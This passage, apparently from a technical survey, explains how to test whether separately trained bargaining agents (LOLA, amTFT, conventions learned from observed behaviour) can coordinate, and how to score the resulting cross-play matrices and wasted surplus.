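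In a bargaining problem, the same term can make each player hold out. An example is the single round of asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky described earlier, with the probabilities p and q as the parameters, both at 0.5. Player 1 would gain if player 2 chose Bach more often, and player 1 can strengthen player 2's reason to do so by choosing Bach more often itself. LOLA therefore adds 3η towards Bach to player 1's slope and, by the same calculation, 3η towards Stravinsky to player 2's. If η is 1, these additions outweigh the ordinary slopes, and the players end up permanently at different concerts, even though they trained together.

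Each LOLA update treats the other player as a simple learner that will adapt. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is wrong whenever both players use LOLA, and calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant". The repeated game leaves more room for agreement, because a policy can respond to the previous round. In Stastny and colleagues' March 2021 draft, LOLA agents nearly always reached an efficient agreement with their training partners. Their policies depended only on the last pair of actions, so the agreements took three forms: always Bach, always Stravinsky, or taking turns. LOLA has no term that favours one of these across runs.

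LOLA also needs access to the other player's parameters. This is easy to arrange when one principal trains both agents in the same run. Otherwise an agent has to estimate the parameters from the other's behaviour, which works less well. In the Coin Game, about 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents collected were their own colour when they had access to the parameters, compared with about 60 per cent when they had to estimate them. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recommends differentiating directly through the other player's learning step instead of using the approximation above, and reports generally better and more consistent results.

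Once the principals deploy their agents, both policies stop learning, so a LOLA agent can no longer influence how its counterpart learns and is left with only the behavior that worked on its training partner.

### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat is easy to apply when "cooperate" and "defect" are single actions, but in a game like the Coin Game, an agent has to work out from a long series of moves whether its partner is cooperating. In 2017 Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) for such games. Their version uses a utilitarian welfare function. Stastny and colleagues let the designer substitute any welfare function w and call the result amTFT(w), but each agent still follows only the welfare function it started with.

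Training begins with a cooperative policy for each player. In the utilitarian version, both agents receive the sum of the two players' rewards at every step. This is equivalent to a single learner controlling both players, so it avoids the convergence problems that can arise when each learner pursues its own reward.

The agent also needs a punishment policy. Lerer and Peysakhovich got one by training both players selfishly, which in the Coin Game produced agents that collected coins of every colour. Stastny and colleagues instead used a harsher policy, trained to minimise the other player's reward. A selfish policy would be a poor threat in Bach or Stravinsky, because selfish learners also tend to reach an agreement in that game.

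During play, the agent follows its cooperative policy and checks its partner's moves. Suppose the agent is player 1. If its partner takes action a in state s, where the cooperative policy would have taken action c, the agent computes a debit:

D = Q₂(s, a) − Q₂(s, c)

Q₂ is the total reward player 2 can expect after that action if both players cooperate from then on. The debit is therefore what player 2 gained by departing from the plan. The agent adds up the debits and starts punishing when the running total W exceeds a threshold T.

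Lerer and Peysakhovich estimated each debit with rollouts, which are simulated continuations of the game. Half of the simulations start with the partner's actual move and half with the recommended one, and the debit is the difference in the partner's average reward between the two halves. Stastny and colleagues found that long rollouts made the estimates so noisy that agents detected defections that had not happened, so they compared only the immediate rewards from the two moves. This reduces the noise but can miss a gain or loss that comes later.

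The length of punishment, k turns, has to make the deviation unprofitable. The agent looks for a k such that

V₂(cooperate now) − V₂(k turns of punishment, then cooperate) > αW

where α is a number greater than 1. (The main text of the 2017 paper prints the left side with its sign reversed, but the proof has it this way round.) After k turns the agent clears the balance and cooperates again. Stastny and colleagues used 20-step rollouts to calculate k.

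In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a player that defects on a cooperator gets 0 instead of −1, so the debit is 1. Each turn of punishment leaves that player with −2 instead of −1, a loss of 1. If α is 2 and we ignore discounting, the punishment must last three turns. A higher T makes the agent more tolerant of errors in its estimates but lets a partner cheat more before being punished. A higher α deters cheating more strongly but makes a false alarm more harmful.

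amTFT judges a partner by how much the partner gained, so it can accept an unfamiliar way of cooperating if the result is the same. Lerer and Peysakhovich compared it with a "grim" agent that defects forever once its partner takes an action it didn't expect. In the Coin Game, amTFT agents averaged 63 points when paired with each other, close to the 68 that unconditional cooperators averaged, while grim agents averaged 2. amTFT's tolerance does not extend to ways of cooperating that divide the gains differently.

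### The inequity-averse welfare function

Stastny and colleagues trained some amTFT agents on the utilitarian function and others on an inequity-averse one:

w(π) = V₁(π) + V₂(π) − β E[|e₁ − e₂|]

E means the expected value, and e₁ and e₂ are running totals of each player's rewards in which older rewards fade. At each step, a player's new total is its latest reward plus γλ times its old total, so the discount factor γ and the parameter λ control how fast rewards fade. The inequality penalty has weight β and is the same whichever player is ahead, so the function is impartial.

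According to the March 2021 draft, these two functions were chosen largely for convenience. Both satisfy a Bellman equation, which breaks the value of a situation into an immediate reward and the value of what follows. Standard reinforcement learning can therefore maximise them, while other welfare functions may need different methods.

The value of β matters a great deal. Suppose the players in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky go to Bach in a share b of the rounds, and training subtracts the inequality penalty at every step. Their average total is 4 + b. Each visit to Bach puts player 1 ahead by 3, so the average gap between the running totals is eventually 3b/(1 − γλ). The average score is

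4 + b − 3βb/(1 − γλ)

This is a straight line in b, so the best plan is always at one end. If β is less than (1 − γλ)/3, the best plan is Bach every time, as it is under the utilitarian function, and if β is greater, it is Stravinsky every time. When γλ is 0.9, the switch happens at a β of about 0.033. Two principals could both describe their agents as inequity-averse but choose different values of β, and end up with agents that can't agree.

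Training on an objective also doesn't guarantee the intended outcome. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, some of the utilitarian runs learned the egalitarian outcome in self-play, and Stastny and colleagues discarded those policies. Discarding them makes sense in an experiment on conflicting principles, but a firm that never checked might deploy such an agent without knowing which division it had learned.

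### How punishment makes a mismatch last

The debit calculation explains why amTFT treats a rival idea of fairness as cheating in some games and not in others.

In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, suppose player 1 is utilitarian and always chooses Bach, while player 2 is inequity-averse and always chooses Stravinsky. Player 2 receives 0 but would have received 1 by choosing Bach, so player 1 calculates a debit of −1 for player 2. Player 2 likewise calculates a debit of −2 for player 1. Each seems to the other to be hurting itself, so the total debit never reaches the threshold for punishment. Neither has any way to respond to the disagreement, so they fail to coordinate in every round.

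In the bargaining version of the Coin Game, a player gains from taking a Disagreement coin, so the debit is positive and the misplaced punishment that Stastny and colleagues observed can begin. After k turns, the punisher returns to its cooperative policy. Its partner's policy has not changed, so the partner eventually takes another coin that is its fair share under that policy, and the punishment starts again.

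Punishment can end a conflict if the other player can learn from it. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this in the Coin Game by fixing one agent's policy and training a new, selfish agent against it. The new agent learned to exploit an unconditional cooperator but to cooperate with an amTFT agent. In a cross-play test both policies are already fixed, so punishment lowers rewards without changing either agent's behaviour.

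Stastny and colleagues also prove that two policies can end up in permanent conflict even when each is optimal for some welfare function. They consider repeated games in which each welfare function has a deterministic optimal plan. Each player follows its plan until the other departs from it once, then switches permanently to the action that minimizes the other's best possible payoff. In self-play, both players follow the same plan, so they never trigger this punishment. In cross-play, the two plans eventually diverge and both players carry out their threats. From then on, each player gets at most the payoff from the best response to the other's punishment.

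In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, player 1's harshest punishment is to choose Bach forever, which limits player 2 to a payoff of 1 per round. Player 2's harshest punishment is to choose Stravinsky forever, which limits player 1 to 2. When both punish at once, both get 0. Each player would choose the same action if it were insisting on its favourite concert, so an observer can't tell punishment from stubbornness by the actions alone.

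The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. But LOLA succeeded in the Prisoner's Dilemma by learning to retaliate, and the March 2021 draft suggests that this learned retaliation would lead LOLA agents from separate runs to punish each other for following different agreements.

### Steering self-play with observed behaviour

If nothing in the reward connects one run to another, a designer can add something that does. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, considered an agent that has to join a group whose conventions are already settled. They gave the training program a small sample of the group's behaviour, consisting of situations and the actions its members took in them. Each agent then maximises

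expected reward + λ Σ log πᵢ(s, a)

Here πᵢ(s, a) is the probability that the agent's policy assigns to action a, which the group took in situation s, and the sum runs over the sample. The weight λ (not the λ in the inequity-averse function) was 1 in the experiments. The added term rewards imitation, while the rest of the objective still trains the agents to play well together.

A few observations can be enough because they only have to select a convention, and the agent learns to play well through self-play. In run B above, player 2 started at 0.4 and the pair ended at Stravinsky. If an observation had led the designer to start player 2 at Bach, both players would have ended at Bach. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a related result for games in which a player's best response moves closer to a convention as its partner does. If two players take turns choosing best responses, starting them with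 observed actions never shrinks the set of starting points that lead to the observed convention, and some observations enlarge it.

The method was tested in three games, including a traffic game in which ten agents moved around a grid with a limited view. Each earned 1 for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 runs, ordinary self-play produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. Twenty observations, two for each agent, were enough to guide a new agent to the convention already in use. Imitating those observations without self-play did not produce a competent driver.

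In a language game, a speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, using any of 20 symbols. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to assign a different symbol to each landmark, and agents trained separately communicated poorly. Imitation alone was enough to train the speaker, which only had to match three landmarks to three symbols, but it failed badly for the listener, which also had to move around. Combining self-play with a relatively small sample to imitate gave good results.

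The last game was a Stag Hunt, in which two agents on an eight-by-eight grid could each collect plants worth 1 or catch a stag together for 5 each. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt together, because hunting earns little when the partner doesn't hunt. Lerer and Peysakhovich had to alter the rewards to train partners that hunted. New agents given a moderate number of observations of these hunters often learned to hunt, and they scored better than pairs trained together by ordinary self-play.

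In all three games, the group already has a stable convention and nobody gains by departing from it. Lerer and Peysakhovich leave conflicting interests to future work. In a bargaining problem, an agent trained this way would learn to accept the division its counterpart already prefers. If both principals used the method, each agent could learn to accept the division that the other's old policy demanded. For example, if both old policies demanded 60 out of 100, both new agents would demand 40 and leave 20 unclaimed.

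### What "separately" can mean

Two agents from separate training runs can still have a lot in common, so a report of a cross-play test should say which of the following choices the runs shared.

- The seed determines the starting parameters and the chance events during training. Changing it alone resembles two firms using the same software without coordinating. *A New Formalism* treats independent runs as a stand-in for people who make their decisions independently but share a general approach to the problem.
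- The code and its settings include the algorithm, the network and the rates of learning and exploration. *Decoding fairness* (2024) found that two simple learners in an ultimatum game came to divide money fairly when they gave weight to both past experience and future rewards. Two principals could therefore obtain different divisions without meaning to. Stastny and colleagues chose their settings by how well agents did in self-play, which gives no preference to settings that also work with strangers.
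- The objective includes the welfare function and any numbers inside it, such as β.
- The training partners determine which habits an agent has learned to accommodate. They may be a single co-trained agent, a varied group or, as in the traffic game, partners steered by samples of real behaviour.
- The simulator is the model of the game in which training takes place, including what it assumes about the other player's rewards. Stastny and colleagues assume that both principals have the same correct model, and acknowledge that real principals may not.

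It is best to start with agents that differ only in their random seed. If they fail to agree, a later failure between agents with different objectives can't be due entirely to those objectives.

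## Pairing the agents and filling in the cross-play matrix

With S training runs, there are S² ways to pair a player 1 with a player 2. The cell in row i and column j of the cross-play matrix holds the result when player 1 from run i plays player 2 from run j. With eight runs, the matrix has eight self-play cells on the diagonal and 56 cross-play cells off it. Filling it in requires no further training.

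### Playing the games

The tester stops all learning before the first game. Under the definition in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), agents may not change their policies when they face an unseen partner. The tester also clears any memory agents would carry between games, so that every game is a first meeting.

Many trained policies sample their actions from learned probabilities. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, tested their agents both as trained and in a "greedy" version that always takes the most probable action. In a bargaining game, the version used can change the deal. For example, an agent that demands 60 in 55 per cent of games and 50 in the rest will always demand 60 in its greedy version. The tester should pick one version in advance and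 use it in every cell of the matrix.

Two deterministic agents need to play single-round Bach or Stravinsky only once, but other bargaining games need many plays. In Deal or No Deal, which is used in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), chance decides which books, hats and basketballs the players divide and how much each player privately values them, so a single game is little evidence of how a pair performs. The paper also keeps a separate payoff table for each player. This is necessary whenever the players' rewards can differ, because the total alone would not distinguish an outcome of (4, 1) from one of (2.5, 2.5).

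The standard error formula gives the number of games needed. If a player gets 50 in half of its games and nothing in the rest, the standard deviation is 25, so the standard error of its average is 2.5 after 100 games and about 0.35 after 5,000. Forkel and colleagues played 5,000 games for each estimate, which took about a quarter of a second in Hanabi, while a single training run for the two-player game took more than 40 hours. The tester can therefore play enough games to make the noise within each cell negligible, and the main constraint is the number of training runs.

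### The two means and the gap

Let V₁(i, j) be player 1's average payoff in the cell at row i and column j, and V₂(i, j) player 2's. For either player k,

self-play mean: SPₖ = (1/S) Σ Vₖ(i, i), summed over all i

cross-play mean: XPₖ = (1/(S(S − 1))) Σ Vₖ(i, j), summed over all i ≠ j

gap: SPₖ − XPₖ

*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) gives these formulas for cooperative games, where both players receive the same payoff. In a bargaining problem, the tester applies them once for each player.

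Scores can be much lower in cross-play than in self-play. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which four agents start at the centre of a five-by-five grid and have to reach four different destinations. There are 24 ways to assign the agents to the destinations. Over ten seeds, ordinary independent learners averaged 990.0 in self-play and 77.4 in cross-play.

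Agents with nearly equal self-play scores can have very different cross-play scores. Forkel and colleagues trained two-player Hanabi agents with different entropy coefficients, which control how strongly training rewards an agent for keeping its actions random. With a coefficient of 0.01, the agents averaged 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With 0.05, they averaged 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 in cross-play.

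A small gap can also result from poor performance, since agents that never agree with anyone have no gap. In Yokai, another cooperative game, Forkel and colleagues closed the gap only by raising the entropy coefficient so far that the agents could no longer learn effectively. The tester should therefore report the self-play and cross-play means along with the gap.

### A demand game with three runs

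Suppose three runs train agents to divide a sum of 1 in the Nash demand game. Player 1 learns to demand 0.5 in run 1, 0.6 in run 2 and 0.7 in run 3. Player 2 learns to demand the remainder, which is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Each cell below gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

| | Player 2 from run 1 (demands 0.5) | Player 2 from run 2 (demands 0.4) | Player 2 from run 3 (demands 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
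| Player 1 from run 1 (demands 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.3) |
| Player 1 from run 2 (demands 0.6) | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.3) |
| Player 1 from run 3 (demands 0.7) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.7, 0.3) |

Below the diagonal, player 1 comes from a run that gave player 1 a larger share than player 2's run did, so the demands add up to more than 1 and both players get nothing. Above the diagonal, the demands are compatible but leave 0.1 or 0.2 unclaimed.

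Player 1's self-play mean is 0.6. Its six cross-play payoffs add up to 1.6, so its cross-play mean is about 0.27 and its gap is about 0.33. Player 2 has a self-play mean of 0.4, a cross-play mean of about 0.17 and a gap of about 0.23. These figures are in this game's units, so the tester has to convert them into a share of the surplus before comparing them with results from another game.

The matrix has a pattern that must appear whenever every run has reached a Nash equilibrium. Within a column, player 1 never gets more than it gets on the diagonal, because the player 1 trained in that column's run is already a best response to that player 2. Within a row, the same is true of player 2. In symbols,

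V₁(i, j) ≤ V₁(j, j) and V₂(i, j) ≤ V₂(i, i)

Averaging these inequalities over all the cross-play cells shows that neither player's gap can be negative. If a gap is negative by more than sampling noise can explain, at least one run stopped before reaching an equilibrium. Kang and colleagues report the gap as an absolute value, which would hide a negative gap.

Stastny and colleagues state a stricter limit, that a player's cross-play payoff cannot exceed the lower of its self-play payoffs in the two runs. This limit holds in the demand game but not in every game. Suppose the players in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky received (2.5, 1.2) when player 1 chose Stravinsky and player 2 chose Bach. Both agreements, (4, 1) and (2, 2), would still be equilibria, but each player would get more from this mismatch than from the agreement it likes less.

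### Keeping the seats apart

Two runs can be paired in two ways, depending on which run supplies player 1. Research on cooperative games usually averages the two results into a single cross-play score. In the demand game, this would be misleading. The payoffs total 0.8 when run 1 supplies player 1 and run 3 supplies player 2, but 0 when the seats are swapped, and an average of 0.4 would hide that difference.

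The average would also hide which agents are safe to deploy. Player 1 from run 1 gets 0.5 with every partner in the table, while player 2 from the same run gets nothing when paired with an agent from either of the other runs. The reverse is true for run 3. A firm that had trained the run 1 agents would need to know which of the two it was deploying.

Stastny and colleagues found a difference like this in the bargaining version of the Coin Game. They scored each pairing so that 0 meant a complete failure to cooperate and 1 meant the best possible result under one of their welfare functions. A utilitarian agent in the first seat and an inequity-averse agent in the second scored 0.12. With the seats swapped, the score was 0.92. This is probably because each agent followed the principle that favoured its own seat in the first case and its partner's seat in the second. Reporting only the average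 of 0.52 would have made the severe failure in the first seating look like a moderate problem in both.

Swapping two agents' seats doesn't always change the result. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, an agent that always chooses Bach and one that always chooses Stravinsky get nothing in either arrangement, but the tester learns this only by filling in both halves of the matrix.

### Grouping the runs by norm

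The overall cross-play mean includes both pairs of runs that follow the same norm and pairs that follow different norms. Suppose ten runs of asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky produce six that always choose Bach and four that always choose Stravinsky. Of the 90 cross-play cells, 42 pair runs that agree and 48 pair runs that don't. The two agents' payoffs total 5 when both choose Bach, 4 when both choose Stravinsky, and 0 when they differ, so the mean total is 2.2. If nine runs had settled on Bach and one on Stravinsky, the mean total would have been 4, even though agents that differ would still get 0.

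Sorting the runs by norm and then averaging each block of the matrix separately is more informative. Forkel and colleagues did this with 40 Hanabi policies, four for each of ten entropy coefficients, which reduced a 40-by-40 matrix to a ten-by-ten one. The blocks on the diagonal contain self-play cells, so the within-group mean for n runs covers only the n(n − 1) cells that pair different runs. In an asymmetric game, the block with group A as player 1 and group B as player 2 must stay separate from the block with those roles reversed.

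When the designer supplies a welfare function, as with amTFT, the groups are known in advance, but the tester should still check in self-play that each run learned the intended outcome. LOLA has no welfare function, so Stastny and colleagues sorted its runs by the welfare function that each one's payoffs came closest to maximising. This worked less well in the bargaining Coin Game, where LOLA mainly produced egalitarian agents. The researchers labelled the runs that were slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian", and found little extra failure in pairings between the two groups. Because the groups barely differed, this result is weak evidence about what happens when norms really conflict.

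The tester should assign these labels from self-play alone. Grouping runs by how well they perform together in cross-play would guarantee that the groups appear incompatible.

### How many runs are enough

Wolski and colleagues observed that cross-play scores tend to cluster rather than spread evenly. This is natural when each run settles on one of a few conventions, and it means a small sample of runs may miss some of them. The simple learners described earlier for asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky end at Bach in about 55 per cent of runs and at Stravinsky in the rest. With three runs, there is a 26 per cent chance that all end at the same concert and the matrix shows no failure. With eight runs, the chance falls to 1 per cent.

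Rarer conventions are harder to detect. If one run in ten follows an unusual norm, a sample of eight runs has a 43 per cent chance of not including it, and getting that chance below 5 per cent takes 29 runs. Published tests often use far fewer. Forkel and colleagues used between four and 48 runs per setting, depending on the game, and Wolski and colleagues used eight because each took up to nine hours to train.

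Ten runs fill 90 cross-play cells, but these are not 90 independent observations, because each run takes part in 18 of them. Forkel and colleagues show that averaging all the cells still gives an unbiased estimate of the mean. The usual standard error calculation is wrong, however, because it assumes independence.

Suppose that one run in ten, on average, follows a norm that no other run accepts, and that any pair containing such a run fails in both seatings. Pairs then agree 81 per cent of the time. A tester who trains ten runs and treats the 90 cells as independent will calculate a standard error of about 4 percentage points, but the true figure is about 17.

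Forkel and colleagues propose using each run only once. The tester trains 2m runs, divides them into m separate pairs and calculates one cross-play score for each pair, x₁ to xₘ. With x̄ as their mean, the standard error is

√( Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² / (m(m − 1)) )

In the example, five separate pairs would give a standard error of about 18 points, nearly the same as the true error of the full matrix. The extra 80 cells therefore add very little precision, though they do show which runs clash with each other. If the tester swaps seats within a pair, the two results come from the same two runs and count as one observation.

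Forkel and colleagues criticise the conventional calculation in their appendix, but they used it for their main Hanabi results to match earlier work and because training was so expensive. They judged an improvement in cross-play from 24.30 to 24.45 to be statistically significant, but they calculated the standard errors behind that judgement in the conventional way, from only four runs.

### Which runs to keep

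It is reasonable to exclude agents that have not learned to play competently, as Wolski and colleagues did, and as Stastny and colleagues did in the Coin Game. Exclusions become a problem when the tester chooses them after seeing the cross-play results. If nine of ten runs agree with one another and the tenth clashes with all of them, pairs agree in 80 per cent of the cross-play cells. Removing the tenth run raises this to 100 per cent, but it also discards the disagreement the test was meant to find.

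In their Hanabi experiments, Hu and colleagues reported the average of all the cross-play cells and a second average that excluded the worst model. A tester can do the same, and can also set the self-play threshold in advance and report how many runs fell below it.

In one of Wolski and colleagues' implementations, a few runs had a large influence. Three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker agents, and those three appear in 36 of the 56 cross-play cells, or about 64 per cent. The researchers argue that using each seed in only one pair guards against a misleading conclusion, but if the pairs are drawn at random, the same share will include a weak seed on average. The advantage of separate pairs is that the standard error shows how uncertain the mean is.

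Choosing the best of several training settings introduces a similar bias, because the highest score is probably due in part to luck. Forkel and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.05 gave the highest cross-play score in Hanabi, then trained four new runs with that setting and reported the results of those runs instead.

Pairing seed 1 of one training method with seed 1 of another, seed 2 with seed 2, and so on saves time but fills only S of the S² cells in the block. It can also hide failures, because two programs that share a seed and most of their code may start with the same parameters and make the same random choices. For example, two firms that both used the simple learners with the same seed would always end at the same concert. Firms that train separately have no way to coordinate their seeds. The definition of zero-shot coordination in *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) allows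 the parties to agree on a learning rule but not on seeds. Matching agents by seed can also hide failures in studies of language-model agents.

### Whether seeds can stand in for separate implementations

Two firms that agreed on a learning rule would still write their own code. Most published cross-play tests change only the seed, so they leave out any differences that separate code would cause. In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues reported the first systematic check of whether those differences matter.

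Researchers trained agents to play the game of Yokai with Other-Play, a method that discourages arbitrary conventions. They created 22 implementations of one base algorithm by varying details such as the network design, the learning-rate schedule, the starting weights and the discount factor. They trained each implementation with eight seeds, which gave 176 policies. They then discarded 11 implementations whose average self-play score was below 5 and paired agents from the other 11, a procedure called cross-implementation cross-play. For two implementations with S seeds each, the cross-play score is the average over all S² pairings of a run from one with a run from the other.

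| Pairing | Mean score | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds, same implementation | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

The difference is 0.04 points, and Wolski and colleagues conclude that different seeds are a reasonable substitute for different implementations. The first interval is wide enough that a real difference of 0.2 or 0.3 points could have gone unnoticed, but a large one is unlikely.

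The filter makes the result somewhat less general. All the implementations that used the simplest type of network, which has no memory, fell below the threshold, so the remaining ones were more alike than the original 22. One team also wrote all of them, and separate firms might interpret the same instructions differently, in ways that no list of settings covers.

Without Other-Play, such details can matter a great deal. In Hanabi experiments by Forkel and colleagues, agents trained with different entropy coefficients were almost perfectly compatible only when both coefficients were high and close to each other. Other-Play is meant to remove arbitrary conventions, so it may also remove most of the differences that could have arisen between implementations.

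Wolski and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one game, Yokai, with one base algorithm and one coordination method. Yokai is fully cooperative, so no implementation could favour one player. In a bargaining problem, a change in the exploration rate or the discount factor can alter which division the agents learn. A matrix of agents that differ only in their random seeds therefore estimates how often agents would fail if their principals used the same code. The rate for independently written agents could be higher.

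## Turning the matrix into a rate of wasted surplus

To judge whether a loss in the cross-play matrix is large, or to compare it with a loss in another game, the tester needs to know what share of the available surplus each pair failed to obtain. For player 1 from run i and player 2 from run j, this wasted-surplus rate is

waste(i, j) = 1 − (V₁(i, j) + V₂(i, j) − d₁ − d₂) / (M − d₁ − d₂)

Here M is the largest total payoff that any two policies could reach, and d₁ and d₂ are the disagreement payoffs. A pair wastes none of the surplus if it reaches M and all of it if it ends at the disagreement point. The cross-play rate is the average over all off-diagonal cells.

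### Scoring the demand game

In the demand game with three runs, where player 1 learned to demand 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, M is 1 and the disagreement payoffs are 0. Waste is therefore 1 minus the sum of the two payoffs.

| | Player 2 from run 1 | Player 2 from run 2 | Player 2 from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 from run 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Player 1 from run 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Player 1 from run 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

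The waste in the six cross-play cells adds up to 3.4, so the mean is 3.4/6, or about 57 per cent of the surplus. The two players' payoff gaps between self-play and cross-play, 0.33 and 0.23, add up to the same figure apart from rounding, because the surplus is 1 and self-play wastes none of it.

Half the cross-play pairs reach an agreement. A tester who reported only that agreement rate would count a pair that left 0.2 unclaimed as a full success. If A is the agreement rate and u is the average share that agreeing pairs leave unclaimed,

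mean waste = (1 − A) + A × u

In this matrix, the rate of wasted surplus is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.133, or about 57 per cent. Breakdowns cause most of that waste, but agents can also waste surplus when they always agree. Two agents that each demanded 0.3 would agree in every game and waste 40 per cent.

The waste rate is a poor measure of how far apart two runs' demands are. If the demands differ by g, one seating leaves g unclaimed and the other breaks down, so the two seatings waste (1 + g)/2 of the surplus on average. A difference of 0.2 gives 60 per cent, and a difference of 0.01 still gives 50.5 per cent.

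### The same loss under other names

Negotiation studies often report the share of the surplus obtained instead of the share wasted. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) calls this share "scaled group surplus", and *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) calls it "final surplus ratio". In both, players with private valuations trade chips, and the measure is the gains from trade divided by the largest gains possible. *Choose Your Agent* cites an earlier finding that all-human groups averaged 0.537, which means they wasted about 46 per cent of the surplus. A high rate of waste in cross-play is therefore hard to interpret without the self-play rate for the same game.

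Other studies count failed negotiations. Researchers of human negotiation have long used both kinds of measure. Tripp and Sondak (1992) assessed impasse rates alongside Pareto efficiency in *An evaluation of dependent variables in experimental negotiation studies*.

The two kinds can rank the same pairs differently. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), Yao, Zou and Hawkins had language models talk and then buy resources from a common pool. If the two agents together asked for more than the supply (an "overdraw"), both got nothing. The table gives results for two pairs in the scenarios with the sharpest conflict of interest. Joint efficiency is the total reward divided by the best possible total, and the optimum rate is the share of rounds that reached that best total.

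| Pair | Overdraw rate | Joint efficiency | Optimum rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-5 Mini | 22.7% | 68.2% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.6% | 79.8% | 34.4% |

The mixed pair found the best allocation less often but wasted much less surplus, because it overdrew less than half as often. If every round counts equally, overdraws account for about half of its 20.2 per cent waste and poor allocations for the rest.

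Leaving out failed negotiations is a worse mistake than choosing the wrong rate. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained a language model to bargain as buyer, seller or both, and counted every trial without a deal as 0. In some settings, training the seller alone or both sides together lowered the deal rate by 4 to 16 percentage points, and total welfare fell too. The prices in completed deals made the trained agents look more successful than they were, because those prices excluded the deals lost through training.

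### Three scores for one set of payoffs

In the demand game, every efficient division has the same total, so that total is the full surplus. Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky is harder to score because the total is 5 if both players always go to Bach, which gives (4, 1), but 4 if they always go to Stravinsky, which gives (2, 2).

In their March 2021 draft, Stastny and colleagues trained LOLA agents on the repeated version of this game. The agents' average payoffs were (2.69, 1.34) in self-play and (1.30, 0.70) in cross-play. The draft reports only these payoffs, and the percentages in the next table are calculated from them.

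| Measure | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Against the largest total, 5 | 1 − 4.03/5 = 19% | 1 − 2.00/5 = 60% |
| Against the frontier, V₁ + 2V₂ = 6 | 1 − 5.37/6 = 10.5% | 1 − 2.70/6 = 55% |
| Against the self-play total, 4.03 | 0 by definition | 1 − 2.00/4.03 = 50% |

The first row applies the formula at the start of this section. The second uses the line that contains every efficient outcome of this game. In a game whose frontier is not a straight line, the tester can get the same kind of score by asking how far both players' gains could grow in proportion. If t is the largest factor by which the pair could multiply both gains over the disagreement point, then

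waste = 1 − 1/t

In cross-play, t is about 2.22, because multiplying (1.30, 0.70) by that factor gives (2.89, 1.56), which lies on the frontier.

In this game, the frontier score depends only on how often the agents choose the same concert. Let b be the share of play in which both choose Bach and s the share in which both choose Stravinsky. Then V₁ = 4b + 2s and V₂ = b + 2s, so V₁ + 2V₂ = 6(b + s), and the waste is 1 − b − s, the share of play in which the agents choose different concerts. Solving the two equations for the cross-play averages gives 20 per cent Bach, 25 per cent Stravinsky and 55 per cent mismatches. For self-play, the shares are 45, 44.5 and 10.5 per cent.

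The same shares explain why the first row is higher. Measured against the largest total, waste is 1 − b − 0.8s, which is the mismatch rate plus a fifth of the time spent at Stravinsky. The Stravinsky term accounts for 5 of the 60 percentage points in cross-play and 9 of the 19 in self-play, so almost half of the apparent waste in self-play comes from rounds in which the agents agreed.

The third row compares the cross-play total with what the same agents achieved in self-play. If the disagreement payoffs are not 0, the tester must subtract them from both totals first. This comparison is useful in large games, where nobody may know the frontier or the largest total. But it does not count waste that occurs in both self-play and cross-play, so agents that always reached the same poor deal, whoever their partner was, would show no loss. The baseline also depends on which outcome the self-play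 runs settled on. With the same cross-play total of 2, the loss would be 60 per cent if every run had settled on Bach and 50 per cent if every run had settled on Stravinsky.

### How the largest total favours one principle

Suppose two inequity-averse agents go to Stravinsky together in every round. They get (2, 2), which is Pareto-optimal, so they waste nothing by that standard, but they waste 20 per cent when measured against the largest total.

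Farias, Trichakis and Bertsimas study this 20 per cent in *The Price of Fairness*. Their price of fairness is the share of the largest total that a group gives up by choosing a fair allocation. It helps someone decide whether fairness is worth that loss. In a test for bargaining failure, however, it combines surplus given up for fairness with surplus lost when bargaining breaks down, and only the breakdown is a failure to agree.

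The 20 per cent also depends on the units of the rewards. If player 2's principal multiplied all its rewards by five, the waste would be zero at Stravinsky and 25 per cent at Bach. The frontier score would stay at zero for both, because rescaling a player's rewards moves the frontier and the outcome together.

Yao and colleagues calculate joint efficiency by dividing by the largest total, and they list falling back on equal splits as one of the ways their agents fail. Treating equal splits as a failure is easier to defend in their game than in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. They built scenarios with several best allocations that could favour either agent equally, so agents that cared about equality could have taken turns.

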